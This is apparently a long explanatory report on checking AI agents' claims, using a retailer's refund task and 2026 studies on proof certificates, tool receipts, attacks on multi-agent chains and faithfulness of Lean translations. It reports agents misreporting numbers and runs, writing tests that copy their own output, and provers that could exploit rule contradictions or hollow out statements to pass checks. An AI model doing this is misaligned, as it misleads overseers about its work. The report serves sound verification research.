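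Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, tested the preconditions on file-management tasks with GPT-5 as the agent. Koomullil originally planned to hide malicious instructions in what the agent read, but GPT-5 refused to follow them more than 95% of the time. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions into the runs, as if the agent had proposed them. These actions included reading password files, deleting other users' files and deleting more files than the task allowed.

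| Safeguard | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| Deny-list, which blocks commands that match known dangerous patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Preconditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 (67%) |

The preconditions did much better than the deny-list, and neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions. But the preconditions' 67% is far below the 95% target Koomullil set in advance. With only 18 actions, the margin of error is wide (44% to 89%), though even the top of that range is below the target.

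The written policy allowed all six of the missed actions. Five came from a sequence of six deletions in a task with a limit of five, so the program correctly permitted the first five and blocked the sixth. The other was an attempt to move a recently changed file, and the policy for that task set no minimum age for files the agent moved.

The checker therefore made no mistakes on these actions, and a better proof system would have blocked the same 12. To block more, someone would have had to write a better policy. A limit of five deletions restricts the damage, but it applies equally to a temporary file and the only copy of the accounts. The missing age condition is a simpler omission, and an easy one to make when each tool has its own list of conditions.

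Koomullil also gives a figure of 12 out of 13, which leaves out the five deletions within the limit. This is a fairer measure of the software, which had not been told to block those deletions. The 67% is more relevant to a user whose files were deleted. Neither figure predicts how well such a policy would work in practice, because Koomullil chose the actions by hand.

The records made the gaps easy to diagnose. Every time the program blocked an action, it recorded which condition failed and what value caused it to fail. When an unsafe action got through, the researcher could see which condition was missing. Outside an experiment, somebody would first have to notice that the action was unsafe.

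The retailer could put a similar check in front of its payment service, for example one requiring that every refund match an order and that no order appear twice in the payment file. The 90 orders that shop staff had already refunded through the till would still pass, because neither condition covers till refunds. Adding a condition that does would be easy once someone knew about the till, provided that the program could read the till's records.

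Koomullil tested two other kinds of certificate, and they show how a valid proof can depend on something uncertain. One blocks an answer if too much of it conflicts with the documents it relies on. In a question-answering test, it caught every contradiction Koomullil had planted but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simple measure of text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. But Lean only checks how the system combines judgements about whether a passage contradicts a claim. A model or a person still has to make those judgements.

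The other certificate concerns document search, where software represents each text as a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. It guarantees that rewording a text will change its numbers by no more than a certain amount. This is useful only if a change of meaning changes the numbers more than a change of wording does. That condition held for 20–30% of short queries and 98–100% of long passages. The mathematics was equally sound in both cases, so a user would have to check whether the condition held for each query.

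### Letting a model find the proof

Some properties need a proof because no program can simply evaluate them. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for such proofs in control engineering. These proofs would show that a system such as a robot or self-driving vehicle will settle into a steady state, or will never reach a dangerous one.

One of their problems can be pictured as a point moving on a flat surface. The point starts within 0.6 units of the centre, and the danger zone is at least 1.8 units from the centre. The model proposed a steering rule and a circle of radius 1. If the point always moves inwards when it is on the circle, it can never get out and reach the danger zone. The circle is a certificate, like the ring of quarrelling staff, because software can check this one fact instead of endless possible paths.

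The proposal gave rise to four conditions:

- the steering stays within its permitted range;
- the starting area is inside the circle;
- the danger zone is outside it;
- the point moves inwards everywhere on the circle.

Automatic solvers confirmed the first three conditions. The movement condition involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver failed to settle it within 30 seconds. A model then wrote a proof in Lean. Lean rejected the first two attempts, but the model used the error messages to correct the proof, and Lean accepted the third.

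The model could write only the proof. Other software set the statement in advance, then rejected any proof that contained a placeholder or an unapproved assumption. Setting the statement in advance matters because, as Appel and colleagues explained, a producer who can change the statement can prove something easier.

The full system verified 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model made a single proposal and got no feedback. Solvers alone could not confirm 22 of the 81 certificates. The system found no certificate it could verify in the time allowed for the other 24 problems, but those designs may still be safe.

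The guarantees apply to the equations, so they hold for the real machine only as far as the equations describe it accurately. The system also accepts a solver's result without checking a proof of it, which makes the solvers part of the trusted computing base.

### Proofs for someone who can't see the data

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent accompany each important action with a proof that it meets an agreed policy. The receiver could check the proof without trusting the agent, repeating its calculations or seeing its private data.

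The method turns a policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. Take the condition that a refund equals the price charged minus the advertised price. The formula is the square of the difference between the two sides:

(refund − (charged − advertised))²

If the retailer charged $50 for an item advertised at $45, the formula gives 0 for a refund of $5 and 1 for a refund of $6. To require two conditions at once, the method adds their formulas. Neither formula can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if both are 0. To require at least one of the conditions, the method multiplies the formulas, because a product is 0 if either factor is 0.

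A succinct proof can then show that the result is 0. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the retailer's bank could check the refunds without seeing the orders.

Gabbay also shows how to make the agent supply its reasoning. In one example, the policy requires a table of powers in which each entry points to the one it came from. A table containing only 2² = 4 fails, although the equation is true, because the step from 2¹ = 2 is missing.

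This is a proposal and includes no measurements of how long the proofs would take. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate would not show that the policy was good, or that the software translating it into arithmetic was free of bugs. The translator would have the same role as Necula and Lee's condition generator, so the receiver would have to trust it too.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

Many false claims are about what a tool returned, and these can be checked with much simpler methods. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for every call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and a few facts from the output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

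The system prompts the model to label each claim in its reply, for example as a direct report of a tool's output or as an inference, and to name the receipt that supports it. Ordinary software then compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails from Alice but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

Basu tested this on 1,800 invented cases in four languages. Two-thirds of them contained a planted error, with equal numbers of each type.

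| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct report | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean cases. The six rates average only 87%, however, and Basu doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is much better than the 45% Basu got by asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers. The check added about 12 milliseconds to each reply.

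Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. The system also depends partly on the model's labels, which matter most for spotting inferences presented as facts. Models supplied the labels in 85% to 92% of replies, and the system treats all claims in an unlabelled reply as unsupported. A smaller technical weakness is that the signature in the published format doesn't directly cover the number of results or the extracted facts, so a careful checker would recompute them from the saved output.

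A receipt makes it hard for an agent to misreport the tool's answer, but like a log, it will still record a false success message. An agent can also get a true but misleading answer by searching the wrong folder.

Receipts could give the retailer the records it needs to check claims (a) and (b). They add so little overhead that it might as well keep them for every run. The retailer would still need to recalculate the total.

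### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Necula and Lee saw the difficulty of automating proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to using their method widely. AI is well suited to this problem because a failed attempt does no harm. The checker rejects it, and the model can try again.

The results in *LLM2Cert* and the matrix multiplication proof show how far this has come, but they concern mathematical statements and are weak evidence of how much work it would take to prove ordinary business software correct. A theorem or a control problem usually states exactly what to prove, whereas for a refund system someone first has to decide what "correct" means for part-refunds, vouchers, returned goods and prices that changed overnight.

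As proofs become easier to produce, writing and reading these specifications will make up more of the remaining work. An agent can draft a specification, but it may write a condition that its own work happens to satisfy. Someone who knows the business therefore has to read the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

Better provers also make errors in the rules more dangerous. A strong prover trained with rewards for getting code accepted might find a contradiction among the rules that a weaker one might miss, and use it to "prove" that unsafe code is safe. The trusted part should therefore stay short, and a new rule deserves at least as much attention as a change to the checker.

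A proof is most likely to be worth the effort for a program that will run many times on data nobody has seen yet. The retailer's billing system is a reasonable candidate, since it prices every order and one fault can affect thousands of customers. The refund script will run once, on orders the retailer already has, so it only needs to be right for those orders. Checking its output line by line is easier than proving that it would work on any possible set of orders.

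## When the agent chooses the inputs to the recomputation

A recomputation shows only that a result follows from its inputs. If the agent chose those inputs, the result can be wrong even if every step of the arithmetic is right. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since finding the data and interpreting a vague instruction are a large part of what the retailer asked its agent to do.

### What an agent can choose

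| Choice | In the refund task | What a matching recomputation would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | The monthly files instead of the order system | Orders that never reached the files |
| Rows | Only orders marked "completed" | Overcharges on partly returned orders |
| Formula | The price on the dispatch date | Customers who paid more than the price they saw when ordering |
| Tolerance | Totals within 1% count as equal | An error of up to $483, or about twelve average refunds |
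| Test | Expected values copied from the script's output | Any mistake in the script |
| Formal statement | "Every refund on the list is correct" | Orders missing from the list |

Suppose the agent keeps only completed orders, which leaves out 60 overcharged orders that customers had partly returned. At the average refund, the retailer owes these customers about $2,400. The programmer writes a new program, runs it on the agent's filtered file and gets exactly $48,317.20. This seems to confirm (c), and (d) is also true because every order on the list was overcharged. But (e) is false, and no program that reads only this file can detect that.

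Claim (d) can fail in the same way. If December had a sale and the agent used the December price list for the whole year, spring orders at full price will look like overcharges. A second program that uses the same price list will flag the same orders.

Even a program with its own data can miss the problem if the programmer compares only the totals. Suppose the agent's list omits 30 overcharged orders and wrongly includes 30 others with the same amounts. The amounts could plausibly match, because a rounding fault may add the same few dollars every time someone buys a particular product. The totals would then match too, but 30 customers would get nothing and 30 would get money the retailer doesn't owe them. The programmer should therefore compare the two lists order by order.

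### Real numbers from the wrong place

The numbers in research papers written by agents are often real but belong somewhere else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers for research integrity. The judge's detailed findings suggest that the agents misdescribed their work more often than they made up results. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they matched the code, but only 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code. One paper, for example, claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

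The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described and 53 did not. Six of those 53 had no source in the agent's files, and the other 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. When the researchers weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, such mismatches made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

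In one paper, the score of 0.9992 reported for the proposed method was actually the score of the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another paper reported that an operation multiplied the overhead by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the agent's files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

The obvious check, searching the agent's files for the reported number, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears in them. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

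Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker without an AI model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around each matching value in the result files. A sentence about a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, for instance, fits an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The program then tries ten slightly different values in place of the real one. It certifies the number only if the match is close enough and the real value fits better than all ten.

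It certified 85 numbers, and people had judged 78 of them to be traceable, a precision of 92%. But it certified only 23% of the numbers in the papers, and most of the rest were traceable too (57% and 72% in the two samples). Certification is therefore good evidence that a number is traceable, while a failure to certify is mainly a reason for someone to check.

The researchers compared the program with a model checker, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same evidence as the human labellers.

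| Checker | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 49% | 7 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 |

The program's false acceptance rate would probably be lower on a whole paper, because the researchers deliberately included extra numbers that it had certified. Of the 52 numbers that both checkers accepted in the comparison sample, 51 were traceable. It makes sense to let the program certify what it can, then have the model sort the rest for a person.

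Two members of the research team assigned the labels, and the papers came from a single benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold elsewhere. Results also differed widely between agents. The program certified 63% of the numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, although the AI judge rated the two agents about equally. The judge applied only two or three traceability tests per paper, so it may have checked mainly the headline figures.

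The retailer's $48,317.20 could be a misplaced number of this sort, such as the total from an early run that left out the December file. A search of the agent's files would find it. The simplest prevention, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend, is to have software insert the figure into the report from the final run's results, so the agent never retypes it.

### Requirements that pass through a model

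An agent also chooses inputs when it turns a request into conditions for someone else to check. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this in a chain of agents. The first agent reads a user's request and passes on the requirements. Two others each propose some of the settings, and a final agent combines them into a decision, such as a payment schedule. The researchers invented 48 tasks with two mandatory requirements each, so that software could score every decision exactly.

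In one version, the first agent passed on the requirements as structured text. In the signed version, it had to quote each requirement exactly from the request and add a condition that software could evaluate. Trusted software confirmed that each quotation was in the request and signed the list. At the end, the software tested the decision against every condition. If the decision failed, the last agent could try once more, and the system refused to act if that attempt also failed.

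The researchers attacked both versions, for example by altering a requirement on its way to the other agents. With the small model Qwen3-8B, 69.4% of attacked runs in the unsigned version ended in an "unsafe commit", a final decision that violated one of the user's requirements. Signing and checking reduced this to 9.0%.

Much of the improvement came from refusing to act. When nobody attacked the system, both versions made a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, and the signed version refused in another 39.6%. With a different model, gpt-oss-20b, the signed version was also safer under attack, but across all conditions it decided correctly 28.7 percentage points less often than the other version. That tradeoff could suit payments, where a refusal sends the case to a person, but could be a poor one for routine work.

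No signed run acted on a list that someone had altered after signing. The remaining unsafe decisions came from lists that were already wrong when the software signed them, because the model had captured only 85% of the requirements correctly. When the researchers supplied perfect lists, there were no unsafe decisions. An attacker who can influence what the first agent reads can also corrupt the list before signing, and the corrupted list will then pass the signature check.

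The final check also depends on the list. In runs where the list was either intact or wrong and the first decision broke a requirement, the software caught 79% of the violations, while a model given the same list caught 59%. The software always evaluates its conditions correctly, so the 21% it missed were due to wrong or missing conditions.

Requiring an exact quotation stops a model from inventing a requirement, but the model can still misread it. It could quote the retailer's promise to refund anyone "charged above the advertised price" word for word and still write a condition that uses the wrong day's price. It is worth keeping the quotation and the condition side by side, because a person can compare them in a few seconds.

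### "Correct" and "nothing missed"

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) proposes classifying checks by who supplied the condition and what a pass guarantees. A pass may mean that everything the agent proposed is correct, or that the agent missed nothing. Yin arranges the checks in levels, and the table illustrates these levels mostly with the refund task.

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass means | Example |
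|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model itself | Nothing guaranteed | The agent reports that it double-checked |
| L1 | Rules taken from the task | The output fits the rules | Every refund has an order number |
| L2 | An independent reference | What the agent proposed is correct | Comparing each listed order with the order system |
| L3 | A property that software can settle completely | Nothing missed, for that property | Applying the refund rule to every order |
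| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | Nothing missed, across the class | A programming language that rules out certain memory errors |

A sixth level, L5, would cover every property of everything, and Yin explains why no checker can reach it.

In one of Yin's tests, a mathematics problem had two solutions, {0, 2}, but the model reported only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. A simpler equation, *a*² = 2*a*, shows what went wrong. Its solutions are also 0 and 2, but dividing both sides by *a* leaves only 2. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, and repeating the check won't reveal the missing 0. A program that solves the equation itself gets {0, 2} and finds the omission by comparing this with the reported {2}.

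Checking each of the 1,212 listed orders is like substituting 2, because it can confirm (d) but not (e). Even applying the rule to every order in the order system could miss some orders if the retailer also sells through an online marketplace that keeps its own records.

Yin's classification is more useful than the experiments that accompany it. The study is small, has a single author and used one family of models. Yin built a system that split each mathematics problem into parts and checked them. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the bare model solved all 20 every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model sometimes split a problem wrongly and gave the checker the wrong parts. The experiment shows that adding a good checker can make a system worse if a model decides what to check. It couldn't show whether such checks help with harder problems,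 because the bare model made no errors for them to catch.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Claim (b), that the tests passed, means little until someone knows what the tests require. Suppose a customer paid $50 for an item advertised at $45, and the script wrongly doubles the $5 refund to $10. If the agent ran the script and copied $10 into the test as the expected value, the test will pass every time.

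A programmer can check the tests without reading them all by adding a deliberate mistake to a copy of the script. If the tests still pass when the copy doubles every refund, they aren't checking the refund amounts. Working out a few cases by hand from the retailer's rule is even better, because the expected values then don't come from the agent.

### Formal statements that mean something else

Proofs have the same weakness. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model has to translate the claim into that statement, and increasingly it is a model.

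*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from a standard theorem that guarantees certain functions reach a maximum. A faithful translation states that there is a point *x* where the function is at least as high as at every point *y*. A bad translation swaps the order and states that for every point *y*, there is a point *x* where the function is at least as high as at *y*. This is always true, because *x* can be *y* itself. Both versions look plausible, and Lean will accept a valid proof of either.

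*Sage* (2026) points out that if a model writes a yes-or-no question as "P is true or P is not true", a prover can prove the statement without determining whether P is true.

Rules about the form of the statement catch only some of these failures. In its first run, the system in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) produced five translations, all of them empty files, which compile without errors. After the developers required some content, the system produced a definition that just meant "true". After they added another safeguard, it produced a correct definition but no theorem.

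*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations have the wrong meaning. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, and two AI judges rejected 67 of them. Human reviewers checked the 67 rejections and confirmed that 54 did not match the original. At least 27% of the agent's compiled translations were therefore wrong.

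Feedback from Lean raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but translations that failed the judges' test of meaning accounted for 22 of those points. A model that keeps editing a statement until the error messages stop can easily remove part of the statement's meaning.

Newer models are much better at this. Without tools, 94% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled. An AI judge rejected 54 of them, but a closer review classed only four as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, so the true error rate is uncertain. It is still very likely to be far below 27% on textbook material. Specifications for a company's own rules may be harder, since models won't have seen them in training.

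Published formal statements can be wrong too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems. The audit software found and proved 398 defects, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. Many of the versions overlap, so the count isn't an error rate.

Some defects come from Lean's own conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0. If someone used these numbers for prices in cents, subtracting the price from the payment would give zero for a customer who paid $45 for a $50 item. A theorem that every difference is zero would then be true even if the retailer had undercharged thousands of people.

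Asking a model to reread its statement isn't enough. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of self-review by AI. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that a person read every important statement before anyone tries to prove it. It also treats repeated failure to find a proof as a reason to check the statement again.

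### The unexplained seeds

Much of the internet's security relies on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen constants. The US standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000. To produce a curve, its designers put a 20-byte string, called a seed, through a hash function and used the output to set one of the constants. For 26 years, anyone could repeat this part of the calculation, but almost nobody knew where the seeds had come from.

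The standard included the seeds, so anyone could repeat the hash and get the same constant. People therefore described the curves as "verifiably at random". But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

A hash makes it impractical to choose the constant directly, but someone can try seeds until one produces an output they want. If one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the NSA would probably find such a curve by trying a few billion seeds. Everyone who repeated the published calculation would still get a match.

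In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude to work out how the NSA had produced the seeds. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the clock time in 1997 and 1998. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, confirmed the finding with a separate program he wrote. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after a start on 16 August 1997.

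This leaves the NSA much less room for manipulation, though it doesn't prove that the agency picked its starting times innocently. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have used any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves each time, it had only about a billion options, or 2³⁰. Cryptographers had described a possible way to plant a weakness, but it needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many, so Valsorda considers it ruled out. It is still unclear why the standards used only about half of the suitable seeds that the generator produced, but allowing for 16 curves per starting time more than covers this.

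Before the discovery, the best available explanation of the seeds was an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke about giving two colleagues a raise. That explanation was wrong. An agent's explanation of why it picked a particular filter may be no more reliable.

The retailer's agent has fewer options than the NSA had, but it also needs fewer. Ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to count sales tax, gift cards or partly returned orders, can produce up to 1,024 different totals. Rerunning the script would confirm any of them. This would matter most if somebody had told the agent to try to keep refunds below $50,000.

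### Taking the choice away, or exposing it

The most direct remedy is for the checking program to fetch its own inputs. It should read the orders from the order system and the prices from the retailer's master list, even if the agent has already saved copies. When the retailer has easy access to both, this deals with altered data and missing rows with little effort. It won't help if the official system is incomplete, as it would be if the order system left out the 90 refunds that shop staff made through the till.

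The retailer can set the rule before it sees any totals. It writes down the dates, the treatment of tax, the rounding and the tolerance, and saves a fingerprint of the document, so that nobody can try different rules until the total looks right. *Signed but Not Safe* did this with its own study plan and listed every later change. Setting a rule early doesn't make it a good one, so the retailer should be able to change it, with a record of who did so and why.

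If more than one choice is reasonable, the programmer can run the calculation each way. If treating gift cards differently changes the total by $40, the choice hardly matters. If using the order date instead of the dispatch date adds $20,000, a manager has to decide which date is right before the company pays any money out. The programmer can also test the script by adding $10 to one overcharged customer's bill in a copy of the data. The total should rise by $10, and if it doesn't, the script is probably ignoring that bill.

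Varying the answer can also expose a bad formal statement. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests problems that have exactly one right answer by trying to prove the statement with different answers. If Lean accepts proofs for two of them, the statement must be wrong. The test flagged 5.4% of statements. In a larger pool of flagged statements, two AI judges agreed that 83% were unfaithful and 8% were faithful. When told that two answers had passed, both judges reversed their verdicts on all of the 8%. The test can't catch every bad statement, but it doesn't depend on a judgment about what the statement means.

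Tracking provenance makes a bad choice of inputs visible but doesn't prevent it. The report can link the total to the run that produced it, with the script version, data source and filters. A reader might then notice the filter "status = completed" and ask about returns. This helps only if somebody looks, so the filters should appear beside the total, not in an appendix.

Omissions need a separate test. A quick first check is to compare the number of orders in each monthly file with the number in the order system. Random samples are less useful when omissions are rare. Suppose the programmer checks 3,000 random orders that aren't on the agent's list and finds no overcharges. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as one in 1,000 unlisted orders could still be overcharged, or about 600 in all. Since a program can check every order in seconds, sampling makes sense only when a person has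 to check each order.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies in a system that writes difficult finance and law questions with reference answers. One agent collects quotations from the sources, searches for omissions that would change the conclusion and works out an answer. A second agent derives an answer from the same quotations without seeing the first agent's conclusions. A third agent compares the two answers and goes back to the evidence even when they agree, because both could rest on the same false premise.

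This comparison exposed defects in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. A later review checked whether the question, the answer and the marking scheme fitted together, and at the first attempt it sent back 47% of the finance tasks and 38% of the law tasks. Often the marking scheme required something that the question hadn't asked for. In this system, a second derivation caught fewer problems than a careful reading of what the task required. Human reviewers found that 93.5% of a sample of 186 finished finance tasks needed no substantive changes.

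### What auditors and election officials do

Financial auditors routinely rely on data from the company they are auditing. When they recalculate a total from the company's spreadsheet, the audit standard AS 1105 also requires them to test whether the data is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it, and to consider whether it is detailed enough for the purpose.

Auditors also trace entries in the accounts back to documents such as invoices, which can reveal entries that shouldn't be there, and trace documents forward to the accounts, which can reveal omissions. Similarly, the retailer can trace listed orders back to the order system for (d) and look for orders from that system in the list for (e).

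Election officials have a similar problem when they check a machine count by drawing paper ballots at random. To draw them fairly, they need a ballot manifest, which lists every container of ballots and how many it holds. They should compile it without relying on the voting machines. If the manifest came from the machines, it could omit a box they had failed to count, and nobody would draw a ballot from that box.

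In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a broader principle called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable error in the result. Paper ballots that voters have checked can make this possible if officials keep the ballots safe and use them to check the count.

The retailer can apply the same principle to its agent. If the agent makes a mistake that nobody notices at the time, somebody could still discover the wrong payments later, provided the order system and the payment provider keep their own records. If the agent can edit those records or holds the only copy, the evidence of the mistake may be lost. The agent therefore shouldn't have write access to the data that the retailer will use to check it.

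### Where checking can stop

No check removes every assumption. The order system has inputs too, someone chose the refund rule, and any check of either would rest on further assumptions. But some assumptions are much safer than others, so replacing "the agent picked the right orders" with "the order system recorded the year's orders" is an improvement, even though the second could also be false.

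Yin suggests that a chain of checks can stop at a proof checker, a definition or an agreed standard, such as a unit of measurement. It can't stop at a second model's opinion, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Few checks on business claims end in a proof or a definition, but facts and rules both have reasonable stopping points.

When checking facts, a good place to stop is a record that the agent can't change and that other people have a reason to keep accurate. The payment provider's record of card transactions is an example, since customers and banks will complain if it is wrong. It would show any till refunds made to customers' cards, so checking it could have revealed most or all of the $3,604.15 that the monthly files missed.

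Comparing two records kept for different purposes is better than checking one of them twice. The order system and the payment provider's records may each contain errors, but they are unlikely to contain the same errors about the same orders. The retailer can then investigate the orders on which they disagree.

For the refund rule, the chain ends with a manager who has the authority to decide which day's price counts. The manager has to read what the retailer promised and choose, perhaps with a lawyer's help. A customer or regulator may later dispute the choice, but rerunning the calculation won't resolve the dispute.

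## Weighing the cost of a check against the cost of an error

Even a check with reliable inputs can cost more than the errors it prevents. If the retailer had a programmer recalculate every figure its agent reported, it would probably lose money. To decide which checks to run, the retailer has to compare the cost of each check with the loss that check is likely to prevent.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, and *L* the loss if someone acts on it when it is wrong. Let *d* be the check's detection rate, which is one minus its false acceptance rate, and *c* the cost of the check. If the retailer acts without checking, it loses *pL* on average. If it checks first, it pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Checking is better when

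*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, or more simply, *pdL* > *c*.

Suppose the refund total has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, roughly the rate per claim in the coding sessions, and a wrong total would cost the retailer $3,000 on average. The programmer's check takes two hours and costs $160. Delay and occasional false alarms add another $40. If the check catches 90% of errors, it saves 0.2 × 0.9 × $3,000 = $540 on average and costs $200, so it is worth running. The check will cost much less next quarter because the programmer can reuse the code.

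Whether a claim is worth checking depends on how it will be used. Testing claim (f), that a rounding fault was the cause, might take $2,500 of an engineer's time. If the explanation will only go into a file, a mistake might cost $500, and even with a 30% chance that the explanation is wrong, the test would save only $135 on average. If the retailer is about to rebuild its billing system because of the explanation, and a mistake would cost $40,000, the same test would save $10,800 on average.

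A retailer that can't estimate the loss can instead divide *c* by *pd* to find the loss at which the check breaks even, about $1,100 for the refund total. The retailer then only has to judge whether a wrong total would cost more than that. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a break-even loss of this kind to value an agent's extra verification, and also counts any change in how many tasks the agent completes.

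The rule makes three simplifications. It leaves out the cost of fixing an error after it is caught, which the retailer should subtract from *L*. It also treats all errors as equally expensive. Suppose nine errors would cost $100 each and a tenth would cost $9,100. A check that catches only the nine small ones has a detection rate of 90% but prevents only 9% of the loss. Finally, the rule uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, even if losing $1 million would bankrupt the retailer.

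When several checks are available, a more expensive one is worth running only if the extra losses it prevents exceed its extra cost over the next cheapest. Anand and Singh (2026) derive this condition for teams of agents in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. Suppose the total has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong total would cost the retailer $1,500. Comparing the number of orders in each file costs $10 and catches half of the errors, which saves $150 on average. The full recalculation costs $200 and catches 90%, including everything the count would catch, which saves $270 on average. The recalculation passes the basic rule, but it saves only $120 more than the count and costs $190 more, so the retailer should choose the count.

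### Acting, checking or declining

An agent can also decline to act, usually by passing the case to a person. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this option and allows for a checker that makes mistakes. In one example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago. It can use the address to send routine documents, but before sending something valuable it should confirm the address, and hold the parcel if it can't. The address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases, so the agent can't decide what to do from the memory's reliability score alone.

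Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, and declining costs 50. A check costs 2 and is right 95% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 such addresses, the check confirms 855 of the 900 right ones and 5 of the 100 wrong ones. It rejects the remaining 140, of which 95 are wrong. If the agent acts only on confirmed addresses, its expected cost is

2 + (0.14 × 50) + 0.005*L* = 9 + 0.005*L*.

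This adds up the cost of the check, the cost of declining after a rejection, and the loss from wrong addresses that the check confirmed. Acting without a check costs 0.1*L* on average, and declining straight away costs 50. Checking is therefore better than acting without a check when *L* is above about 95, and better than declining straight away when *L* is below 8,200.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Act unchecked | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
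|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 7 | 50 | Act |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 50 | Check |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 52 | 50 | Decline |

If *c* covered only the check itself, the basic rule would favour checking once the loss reached about 21. The threshold is higher here because the check sometimes rejects a correct address, and because the agent still incurs a penalty for declining after it catches a wrong one.

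If the loss from acting on a wrong address were 50, the check would be worth nothing even if it were free, because the agent would act whatever the result. After a rejection, the address has a 68% chance of being wrong, so the average loss from acting would be 34, which is still less than the loss from declining. A rejection raises the risk to 68% and a confirmation lowers it to 0.6%, but weighted by how often each happens, they average out to the original 10%, so the expected loss from acting is 5 with or without the check. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that information can't reduce the average loss from an action that someone will take anyway.

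If an error would cost 10,000, the agent would decline whatever the result of the check. Even after a confirmation, the remaining 0.6% risk would cost 58 on average, more than the cost of declining. So when the stakes are high, a weak check may not be enough, and the agent needs either a better check or a person to take over. A perfect checker would be worth up to 45 however large the loss, because it would save the cost of declining in the 90% of cases where the address is right.

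Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, software that reviews an agent's actions before they happen. It identifies the stored facts that an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and picks the check with the largest expected saving. After each result, it decides again whether to act, check something else or decline. Wang's team tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. In many of the tests, they changed a fact after the agent had stored it, without telling the agent.

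| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.67% | 0 | 100% |
| Run every usable check | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% |
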